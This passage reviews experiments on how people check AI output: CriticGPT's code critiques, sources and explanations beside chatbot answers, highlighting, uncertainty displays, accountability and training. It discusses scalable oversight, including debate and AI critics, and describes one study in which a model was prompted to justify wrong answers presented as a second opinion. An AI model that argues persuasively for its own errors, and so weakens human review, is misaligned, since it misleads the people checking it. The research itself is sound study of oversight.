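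McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of computer code rather than summaries. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, mainly on bugs that people had planted. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT and described the bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

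In one of the paper's examples, a function should open files only from the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's version checked whether the file's location started with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass this check. A programmer might not have thought of that objection, but can test it in seconds.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors from the pool OpenAI used for ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries. When the code contained ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred the AI's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

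### False alarms

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. How many depended partly on a setting that the researchers could choose. The system searched over 28 candidate critiques and selected the one with the highest value of

r + λn

where r is a second model's prediction of how highly people would rate the critique, n is the number of passages in the code that the critique objects to, and λ is the weight given to length. A higher λ produces longer critiques, which tend to include more of the real bugs and also more imaginary ones and quibbles. It is the same trade-off that a human reviewer faces in deciding how suspicious to be.

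People helped mainly by removing false alarms. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often deleted some but less often added their own. The resulting reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

Both sets of test code contained known bugs, so the results don't show what a critic does to a reviewer's work when most of the code is sound. When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as with the answers that people rejected from the rigged chatbot, and each false alarm takes time. Suppose that a critic objects to 80 of 100 faulty programs and to 180 of 900 sound ones. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each objection would work for about 43 hours, 30 of them on sound programs. (These rates are invented, and newer critics may do much better.)

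McAleese and colleagues also report that CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that people had rated "flawless", even though most of those answers contained no code. This is good evidence that a critic can find errors people overlook, but the count alone doesn't show how many sound answers the critic also faulted.

### Explanations and sources beside a chatbot's answer

Chatbot users usually get an answer with an explanation, and sometimes links, but rarely a critique. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and links separately and together with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictitious model whose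 responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of these answers were wrong.

The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. This probably explains why participants who saw only an answer agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The last row of the table averages the results for right and wrong answers.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
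|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Participants' overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong. The catch rate was 21.8% for a bare answer, 31.8% with sources alone, and only 23.1% with both sources and an explanation, so the explanation seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of the sources.

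People accepted more right answers when they saw both sources and an explanation, which matters more as the model improves, so sources alone may not be the best choice everywhere. If people kept agreeing at the rates in the table, the two designs would give equal overall accuracy with a model that is right about 57% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would score about 74% with both and 69% with sources alone, but they would score 90% by copying every answer. For an accurate model, the case for sources therefore depends on how much harm its few errors do.

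Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any and 19.5% when no sources were offered. People who open sources may be more careful in general, so opening them may explain only part of the difference.

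The 37.0% means that people who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, even though the sources were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. Links in everyday use are often worse, as Oumi's test of AI Overviews showed.

Some participants judged answers by whether they included sources. One wrote that an answer without links was "a red flag", and 29 said they had rejected answers for this reason. The presence of sources could not help them tell right answers from wrong ones in this experiment, because both kinds included sources equally often. Others said sources made an answer more credible, which would be a poor reason to accept it if these participants never opened the sources.

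### Explanations that contradict themselves

An explanation can still expose an error if it contradicts itself, as did three of the 12 that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. According to another, skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but the figures it gave were 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

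People agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. When the explanation contradicted itself, they still agreed with 69.7%, even though the numbers that refuted the answer were on the screen. Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers didn't plant them, so something else about those questions could account for part of the difference.

None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves. A contradictory explanation had a different s1 and s0, so it carried information. If models' consistency improves more than their accuracy, readers will lose this cue.

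### Passages compared with an AI's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared sources and explanations in a task that involved only checking. An AI had extracted five details from each of three articles about protecting threatened animals, such as the location of a study and its main finding. The 162 participants marked each detail as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the details were plausible errors that the researchers had asked the model to produce, such as "Alberta, Canada" as the location of a study in Scotland.

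A third of the participants had the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs that an ordinary search method had selected for sharing the most relevant words with the question and answer. The rest saw an LLM's explanation. The researchers excluded articles for which participants had apparently not opened this material, so the results mainly show how well checking works rather than whether people check.

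| | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

The last two rows follow from the others. If 30% of answers are wrong and k is the catch rate, then

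share of correct judgments − share of answers accepted = 0.3(2k − 1)

because people judge a right answer correctly by accepting it and a wrong one by rejecting it. For the full article, the difference is 14.2 percentage points, which gives a k of about 74%.

People who read LLM explanations missed about 60% of the errors, more than twice the share missed in either of the other groups. They made up for it by rejecting hardly any right answers, and the differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Anyone who looked only at the overall accuracy row would therefore conclude that LLM explanations are harmless and fast.

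The explanations would look even better if there were fewer errors to find. If 10% of the answers were wrong and people behaved in the same way, the group with explanations would judge about 92% of answers correctly, compared with 89% for the group with the full article and 84% for the group with passages. But wrong answers that reviewers accepted would make up about 6% of all answers in the group with explanations, compared with about 2% in the group with passages. Which result is better depends on whether missing an error does more harm than discarding a right answer, and in a medical dataset it probably does.

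Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they gave the model the answer and prompted it to justify why the answer was appropriate. So for many of the errors, participants saw an argument for the wrong answer presented as a second opinion. Despite the prompt, the model sometimes explained that an answer was wrong, which may be why people caught as many as 40% of the errors. A model given neutral instructions would probably have supported fewer errors. The experiment therefore tests explanations that defend an answer, and provides less evidence about AI checkers that try to determine whether it is true.

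The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI whose answers they were checking. People who saw them rated their trust in the AI at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 in the group with the full article and 4.3 in the group with passages. They didn't trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

How much the aid mattered depended on the kind of answer. When the answer was a location or a technology, people judged it about equally well with any of the three aids. For lists and summaries, they did better with the full article than with an LLM explanation. People who had only passages tended to reject more of these answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not contain everything needed to confirm them. Passages seem to be a good substitute for the full article when the fact appears in one place, but people may need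 the full article to check a claim that draws on all of it.

An earlier experiment with 80 crowd workers reached a similar result. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared LLM explanations with passages from a search system as aids for checking claims. People relied too much on the LLM when its explanation was wrong, and the researchers concluded that explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the passages. As Kim and colleagues note, the experiment had only 16 people per condition, so it could detect only large effects, but two larger experiments have since found similar results.

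### Help that moves people towards the model's errors

The largest of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), looked at what happens to the errors people would have avoided on their own. In the study, 416 people made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions from eight datasets, with tasks such as checking facts, spotting deceptive messages and deciding whether a household robot should refuse a task. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer from a committee of three people and compared it with the answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash.

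They define two quantities. Let H be 1 if the committee is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let A be the same for the AI. The opportunity is the share of questions on which people could correct the AI, and the risk is the share on which they would replace a right answer with a wrong one:

opportunity = Pr(H = 1 and A = 0)

risk = Pr(H = 0 and A = 1)

People working without help answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly. The two often got different questions wrong.

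| | Committee right | Committee wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 49.8% | 15.5% (risk) |
| Sonnet wrong | 12.7% (opportunity) | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the committee would be right on 78.0% of the questions, 12.7 percentage points more than Sonnet alone. That gain is possible only as long as people keep getting those questions right.

Shi and colleagues then tested two forms of help. In one, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each, without marking its top choice. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about. People could edit its answers and answer the rest themselves.

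| | No help | List of answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because losses and gains nearly cancelled out. With Sonnet's list, the committee lost 16.1 points on the 34.7% of questions that Sonnet got wrong, and gained 7.3 points on the 65.3% that it got right:

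−(34.7% × 16.1) + (65.3% × 7.3) = −5.6 + 4.8 = −0.8 points

The opportunity shrank from 12.7% to about 7.1% of all questions. With Gemini's smaller questions, people gained 11.5 points where Gemini was right and lost 14.4 points where it was wrong, for a net gain overall. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the smaller questions, but people became better at approving safe plans.

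### What the comparison can and cannot show

These figures don't establish that AI help makes reviewers worse at catching errors. Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people to the conditions at random.

The group without help answered the questions without seeing the model's answer, so the 36.7% does not measure how often people caught the model's errors. A fair test of the list as a review aid would compare it with showing people Sonnet's answer alone, which might have biased people towards its errors at least as strongly. The results do suggest that people who see a model's suggestions before they answer lose some of the independence that makes them useful as a check.

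Some of the harm occurred because the helping models could not search the web, while the versions used for comparison could on two of the datasets. On one of those datasets, a set of 300 factual questions, committee accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's list. Leaving that set out would turn the overall loss of 0.8 points into a gain of about 1.3. But on 120 questions about bias and fairness, both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

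The researchers' records also show that when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and a right one was also on the list of alternatives, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, but the reasons it gave may have revealed it, or people may have favored the same wrong answer on their own.

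Breaking a question into parts can also steer people. In one case, two chatbot replies were nearly the same, but one ended by asking about a film that the user had seen. Gemini had filled in parts stating that the user's message mentioned no film, that the question about it was therefore irrelevant, and that the other reply was better. All three people with this help chose the other reply, while all three without it chose the one that the user had preferred. The film probably came up earlier in the conversation, which nobody could see, so following Gemini here was not necessarily bad reasoning. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, leaving people little to do but approve its work.

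Help can cause errors even when the model has the right answer. Gemini was asked to identify a Danish film director from three birth years and correctly named Nicolas Winding Refn, but the interface showed only its intermediate steps. The three people who saw these steps each started from a different one that Gemini had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director. One of the three people without help found the right director.

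### Whether a second AI is a second opinion

Two models from different companies catch each other's mistakes less well than their accuracy suggests, even though they differ in their training. Shi and colleagues measured how closely errors coincide on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two judges are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. Sonnet and Gemini scored 0.60, and the models scored 0.41 when paired with the human committees. On seven of the eight datasets, people without help were right more often than Gemini on the questions Sonnet got wrong, even though they were less accurate than Gemini overall.

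A second AI that only gives its own answer is therefore a weaker check than it looks, though probably a better one than self-reflection by the first model. Software also can't easily decide whether to believe the AI or the people when they disagree. The researchers tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than always believing whichever of the two was more accurate overall. Confidence is somewhat informative, as the highlighted figures in the search experiment showed, but in this study it wasn't informative enough to identify the questions on which people were right.

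A critique differs from a second answer because people can often test its objections. A programmer who reads CriticGPT's comment about "/safedir" can test it by creating a folder with a similar name. But if the objection is "this summary is misleading", the reviewer has to judge the summary again, with an AI's opinion in mind. I therefore expect critics to help most with programming and checking facts against a document, and least with questions of taste or motive.

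People may also read a critique differently if they already know which answer the AI favours. *Confirmation bias* (2025) distinguishes automation bias from confirmation bias, the more general tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The paper is about scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. In one such method, debate, two sides argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. According to the paper, this judge would ideally start without an opinion and not know which side the untrusted model favours. A chatbot, by contrast, presents its answer first, so the reader already has a reason to agree with the arguments that follow.

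One remedy is to show people an AI's search results and evidence but not its conclusion. Jain and colleagues (2026), cited by Shi and colleagues, found that people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw only this material. Another is to have a model argue both for and against a claim. Irons and colleagues describe this as promising, although it may not remove overreliance altogether.

Of the aids tested, passages from a source come closest to independent evidence. Someone else usually wrote them before the AI answered, so a wrong answer can't change their content. They lose some of that independence if the AI chooses which passages to show, and most of it if another model wrote the page. Explanations from the model that gave the answer mostly restate its view, as do lists of its other candidate answers and sets of smaller questions it has already answered. Critiques from a second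 model fall in between. That model may share the first one's blind spots, but each objection a reviewer can test is new evidence.

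## Prompts, warnings, friction and accountability as ways to make people check

In the experiment with the fictitious model Theta, most participants never opened the sources beside its answers. An aid can't help people catch errors if they ignore it, so designers and employers also try to change how people behave. They can make people think before seeing an answer, mark doubtful passages, post a warning, hold somebody responsible for mistakes or offer training.

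Ibrahim and colleagues describe three judgments that seem to influence whether someone relies on a model: how likely the model is to be right, how likely the person is to be right without it, and how much depends on the outcome. Warnings and displays of uncertainty affect the first judgment, and accountability affects the third. A good intervention makes people reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, and it takes less time and patience than the errors would.

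### Thinking before the answer arrives

"Cognitive forcing" designs interrupt quick judgment and push a person to reason. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice by making people give their own answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it.

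These versions act at different points. People who have already answered can compare the AI's answer with their own, so they are more likely to notice an error without looking anything up (d0 in the earlier formula). A wait gives people time to form a view, but they may not use it for that. A button lets people who know the answer skip the advice, along with any errors in it.

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing people an explanation of the advice, but people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it. The benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. In the experiments with the rigged chatbot, such people already followed fewer wrong answers, so cognitive forcing may do less for the people who are more likely to follow them.

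The result predates chatbots, and some versions may carry over badly. People often ask a chatbot because they have no answer of their own, and a demand to answer first then produces only a guess. A button may not slow them much either. When unpaid participants in the film trivia experiments had to request the AI's answer, they usually did. Answering first also leaves some of the harm in place. The dermatologists who tested CORA committed themselves before they saw its answer, and they still gave up about a third of the right answers that it contradicted. (Everyone in that study answered first, so it can't show how many they would have given up otherwise.)

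Writing is harder to protect this way because a draft has no single answer for the writer to give first. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies of overreliance mostly used multiple-choice decisions. It proposes an interface that prompts writers to reflect and explores measures of AI influence based on text similarity. These measures don't detect errors, because a writer who copies a false paragraph scores as high as one who copies a true one.

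Interruptions are also more annoying in the middle of writing a paragraph than before a yes/no decision. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance or trust. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested a gentler approach, telling writers about values the AI might have. This made them rely on it less without interrupting their work. But writers who rely less on an AI may reject its good suggestions as well as its bad ones.

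### A search assistant that withholds the answer

Questions are another way to make people think. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it stated the reason.

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that coaches people in judging information but doesn't answer their question. They gave each of 261 people one of three medical questions: whether antioxidants help with female subfertility (they don't), whether melatonin helps with jet lag (it does), or whether traction, a treatment that stretches the spine, helps with low back pain (it doesn't). Everyone could use a search engine. One group saw only links, a second also saw an AI overview that the researchers had instructed to give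 the wrong answer, and a third saw the links and the wrong overview with the coaching chatbot beside them. The chatbot taught people, for example, to leave a page and see what other sites say about the same claim.

| | Links only | Wrong overview | Wrong overview and chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one search result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
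| Average confidence, out of 7 | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

The chatbot group did nine points better than the group with the wrong overview alone, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, this could easily be chance. They did almost 14 points worse than the group with only links. Bink and colleagues say the chatbot group matched the links group, because the difference was not significant at the strict threshold they set for testing four hypotheses. But the p-value was 0.043, which means a gap this large would appear only about 4% of the time if the two designs were equal. The chatbot probably did not undo all the harm of the wrong overview.

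All but three of the 92 people in the group wrote to the chatbot, almost always before they searched. Their conversations lasted three minutes on average, and the researchers had expected the whole study to take seven. Fewer than half of the group then opened any search result. The chatbot was meant to encourage checking, but it seems to have used up the time that people were willing to spend checking.

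Across all groups, 62.0% of those who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40.0% of those who did not. The gap exaggerates the benefit of opening results, because many who opened one were in the links group and had never seen the wrong overview.

Even a careful searcher could have gone wrong here. Result snippets with only a "yes" answer were about twice as common as those with only a "no" answer, and 56.0% of people's first clicks were on "yes" snippets, compared with 1.8% on "no" snippets. The right answer was "no" for two of the three questions, and only 41.7% and 32.6% of people got those right, compared with 89.4% for the third, about melatonin. The snippet counts pool all three questions, so some of the extra "yes" snippets may have been correct. More checking would not help much if the pages people find repeat the error.

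Some participants liked being made to think. Others found the questions tedious, and one told the chatbot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". That is a fair description of the problem with coaching somebody who wants an answer now. But the researchers hoped to build skills that people would use in later searches, and a single question asked right after the coaching is a poor test of that.

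### Highlighted errors at Accenture

Friction is any feature designed to make a process slower or more effortful. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (2024) describes an experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture that tested friction on ordinary office work. According to Fortune (2024), the participants were 140 Accenture research professionals. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles. They received ChatGPT's text for each, could use as much of it as they liked, and could consult any source.

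The researchers randomly varied the highlighting. One group saw plain text. Another saw possible errors in orange and, below the text, a blue list of things the prompt had asked for but ChatGPT had left out. A third group saw both, plus passages in purple that matched the prompt and reference sources and were therefore probably right.

| | Plain text | Errors and omissions marked | Errors, omissions and matches marked |
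|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Time, compared with plain text | – | no significant difference | 43% longer (first summary), 61% longer (second) |

People with plain text also missed more errors than people in the other groups, by 31% in the first summary and 10% in the second. If these are relative figures, highlighting reduced missed errors by about 24% in the first summary and 9% in the second.

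The gain in detecting omissions is large, and reviewers otherwise find omissions hard to see, as with AI-written clinical notes. But people still missed about half of the omissions even with a list of them below the text. Perhaps they didn't read the list, or thought some items didn't belong in a summary.

Marking the passages that were probably right added time without any visible benefit. A task that took an hour with plain text would have taken about 86 to 97 minutes with those passages marked. When only errors and omissions were marked, the experiment detected no slowdown, but with fewer than 50 people per group, it could have missed a moderate one.

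The highlighting combined software and human judgment, and participants were told that it belonged to a hypothetical tool. A real tool would have to find the errors by itself and would miss some, and a reader who sees some sentences highlighted may assume that the rest are correct. Similarly, in Skitka's flight task, people with an aid overlooked many of the events that it failed to report.

Whether highlights help overall then depends on how many of the errors they cover. Suppose that readers catch 30% of errors in plain text. With highlights, they catch 60% of the marked errors but only 10% of the unmarked ones, because their attention has gone elsewhere. If m is the share of errors that the tool marks, the catch rate is

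0.6m + 0.1(1 − m)

which exceeds 30% only if m is above 40%. A tool that marked 70% of the errors would raise the catch rate to 45%, and one that marked 20% would lower it to 20%. These figures are invented. The Accenture researchers did plant some unmarked errors, which could have supplied real ones, but MIT Sloan Management Review reports no separate result for them. The experiment therefore leaves open whether highlights draw attention away from what they miss.

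The participants' final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, even though they were free to write their own. Any errors they didn't notice probably ended up in those summaries.

### How finely to mark doubt

Highlights at Accenture pointed to particular errors, but a model can also display how uncertain it is. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it matters how finely this display divides the answer. They asked 192 adults in the United States, most of them with a university degree and none in a medical job, eight hard yes/no questions about medicine. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, and half of these answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in the answer or search Google in a panel on the same page.

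A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty at all. For another quarter, a bar showed the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer. A third group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own figure. For the last group, the words of the answer had a red background, darker where the model had been less sure of its choice of word. The system calculated a word's uncertainty as

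u = 1 − exp(a)

where a is the average log-probability of the word's tokens. A word made of one token that the model had given a probability of 90% would have an uncertainty of 10%.

| | No marking | Whole answer | Arguments | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
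| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the displays made people more accurate or changed how long they took. People who saw no marking caught 48.3% of the wrong answers, and no other group did better. Marking single words increased overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, by about as much for wrong answers as for right ones.

Red highlighting did help in the experiment on choosing a vehicle, but there the researchers coloured only numbers and picked an error to which the model gave a low probability. In a medical paragraph, a model may give "physician" a low probability just because "doctor" would fit equally well. Red shading is then a poor guide to accuracy, and the many pale words may reassure readers. Some participants called the shading distracting.

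Marking the whole answer may have made people check more selectively. Participants in that group reported searching the internet for 51% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones. The difference was not significant in the group without marking or the group with marked words. This evidence is limited because a gap can be significant in one group and not in another even if the two gaps are similar in size, and because the searches were self-reported.

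The computer logs show a clearer pattern for the diagram. People who saw it ran searches on 33.9% of the wrong answers and 15.7% of the right ones. Overall, they searched on 24.7% of answers, compared with 34.2% for people who saw no marking, and they clicked on fewer links. Villavicencio and colleagues regard this drop as a risk, because people may treat the diagram as a substitute for checking. But the group without marking searched at about the same rate for right and wrong answers. If that rate was close to 34% for both, the diagram mainly reduced searches on right answers.

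### What selective checking is worth

A check on a right answer usually costs time and changes nothing. Let v₁ be the chance that a person checks a wrong answer, v₀ the chance that they check a right one, and e the error rate as before. The share of checks that fall on wrong answers is then

e·v₁ / [e·v₁ + (1 − e)·v₀]

When people are equally likely to check wrong and right answers (v₁ = v₀), the share of their checks that land on wrong answers equals the error rate, e. If 10% of answers are wrong, someone who checks at random spends nine checks out of ten on right answers.

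The table applies the experiment's rates to 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. The comparison is rough because half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, and because one row uses what people reported while the other uses logs.

| Display | Wrong answers checked | Right answers checked | All checks | Checks needed at random to reach as many wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 51 | 360 | 411 | 510 |
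| Arguments | 34 | 141 | 175 | 339 |

The diagram would let people check the same number of wrong answers with about half the effort. General suspicion doesn't save effort in this way, because it raises v₁ and v₀ together.

Suspicion does more harm when people reject answers without checking them, because most of the rejected answers are then likely to be right. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT about quiz problems. In 46 cases (14.6%), students ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong, while in 13 cases (4.1%) they followed an incorrect suggestion. The paper concludes that the students did not over-rely on AI. But the counts also depend on how often ChatGPT was right. If it was right far more often than wrong, students had many more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

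Better targeting still doesn't help people who look up a question but can't resolve it. One participant in the uncertainty study reported carefully verifying the answers through web search and being very confident, but got half of them right, no better than guessing. The questions were meant to be hard for most lay people or search engines to answer. In the earlier formula, these displays affected v, but d1, the chance that a check exposes the error, stayed low.

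### Standing disclaimers

The same notice that a chatbot can make mistakes appears beside right and wrong answers, so it can't help people tell which answers are wrong. It can remind them that errors exist, and a warning helped somewhat when Nahar's team tested one on mostly false answers. Metzger and colleagues (2024), cited by Villavicencio and colleagues, also found that disclaimers about a model's limitations can reduce excessive trust.

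Many people already know to check, so another reminder would probably add little for them. In the uncertainty study, participants who saw no marking often checked anyway, and some explained that they had gotten wrong answers from chatbots before.

People also respond less to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation, and a permanent notice is especially prone to this. If 10% of answers are wrong, the notice accompanies a correct answer nine times out of ten, and readers who don't check will rarely learn which answer was wrong. A warning that appears only on doubtful answers should lose its effect more slowly, because people who check those answers will find errors more often.

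Unlike a fixed notice, a model's wording can vary with its confidence. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on the model when it was wrong. An impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect. The task can also matter. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer, highlighting and answers that left the conclusion implicit on two kinds of task, and it warns that its results may not hold for others.

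### Making somebody answer for the result

The experiments with the rigged chatbot and the film questions suggest that paying people for accuracy reduced the share of wrong answers they accepted. Employers more often rely on responsibility. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments on responsibility, in which 1,370 participants read a scenario about a service job and then reviewed AI output.

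In the first, they worked for an imaginary marketing agency and had to accept or reject four AI-written posts for a clothes shop. Some read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, submit it to a manager and justify their decisions. Others read that a basic check was enough and that no manager would look at their work. Two of the posts were wrong. One said the shop was open around the clock, although the instructions gave ordinary opening hours, and the other promised free shipping on every order when only orders over $50 qualified.

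People who felt less accountable reported more complacency about checking. Those who reported more complacency were more likely to accept incorrect posts, but no more likely to accept correct ones. Le and Kunz conclude that lack of accountability is the main driver of complacency.

The results support a more modest claim. The analysis used how accountable people said they felt, not the instructions they were randomly given, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully. The instructions also raised that feeling only slightly, from 5.63 to 6.07 on the scale. Felt accountability had no clear relation to accepting wrong output except through self-reported complacency. For the post about free shipping, the direct part of the relation was toward accepting the post more often and was twice as large as the opposite part through complacency, though it could have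 been due to chance. Combined, the two parts give no sign that people who felt more accountable rejected that post more often.

In one of two later experiments, feeling unaccountable was most strongly associated with complacency when the task was complex and the workload heavy. Making overloaded staff responsible for checking may therefore still help, though lightening their workload would help too. The other experiment varied what people were accountable for. When participants expected to be assessed on whether they had followed the procedure, those who were more complacent were more inclined to accept the AI's incorrect letter about a warranty claim. When they expected to be assessed on the outcome, including the customer's satisfaction, that link disappeared. A sign-off sheet makes people accountable for following the procedure, and they can complete one without catching any errors.

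Presenting AI as an employee may make people feel less responsible for checking its work. Fortune (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group study in which people found fewer planted errors in a document, and felt less accountable for it, when it came from a named AI "employee". Success, which appears to describe the same study, adds that 1,261 managers and executives took part, that only 813 responses counted as reliable, and that differences across the whole sample were small. The effect was clear only among managers whose companies already treat AI as an employee. They monitored the work of "Alex-3" 16% less intensively than that of an unnamed AI tool, and relied more on other people to catch what they missed. Those companies may also differ in other ways.

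### Training

Training aims to change the user rather than the interface. In principle, it takes time only once and then helps with every chatbot, including those that show no warnings. But the physicians in Pakistan had taken 20 hours of training, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

Recent trials of teaching students about LLMs have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students managed their use of an LLM in a science task. It cites a 2025 trial by Puppart and Aru, which found that a short course did not reduce overreliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. Both results can be true, because students may learn to ask better questions and use the model at better moments but still not recognise a wrong answer. A lesson on how LLMs fail could raise v in the earlier formula, but spotting a mistake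 in a physics problem also requires some knowledge of physics.

Teachers can also change the assignment. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites work by Toker and Akgun, who found that more complex tasks can reduce students' reliance on generative AI. Le and Kunz's result for complex tasks seems to conflict with this, but their participants were checking finished output, and a heavy workload contributed to the result.

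### Whether the effects last

Most of these experiments measured people while the intervention was still present. The uncertainty study took about 24 minutes per person, the search assistant was tested on one question, and Le and Kunz's participants each reviewed one scenario. Such short tests can't show whether people would still look at a red bar in the third month of seeing it.

At Accenture, the advantage of highlighting in finding errors fell from 31% in the first summary to 10% in the second. This drop is consistent with habituation, but the second text may have contained different errors. There was also little sign that people had learned from the highlights. Afterwards, the groups barely differed in how strongly they agreed that they were more aware of the types of error to look for.

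The life-support experiment is more encouraging because students who had seen the aid fail early kept checking thoroughly even as their trust recovered. However, the evidence that this effect lasts comes only from within the experiment, and the effect followed an actual failure, which chatbot users seldom notice unless they check.

Training and coaching have the strongest claim to a lasting effect because people are supposed to keep the skill afterward. To test this fairly, researchers would have people use an ordinary chatbot weeks later, plant a few errors among many correct answers, and count how many of each people reject. One participant thanked the search assistant and promised to use its advice in future, and such a test would need to find out whether they did.
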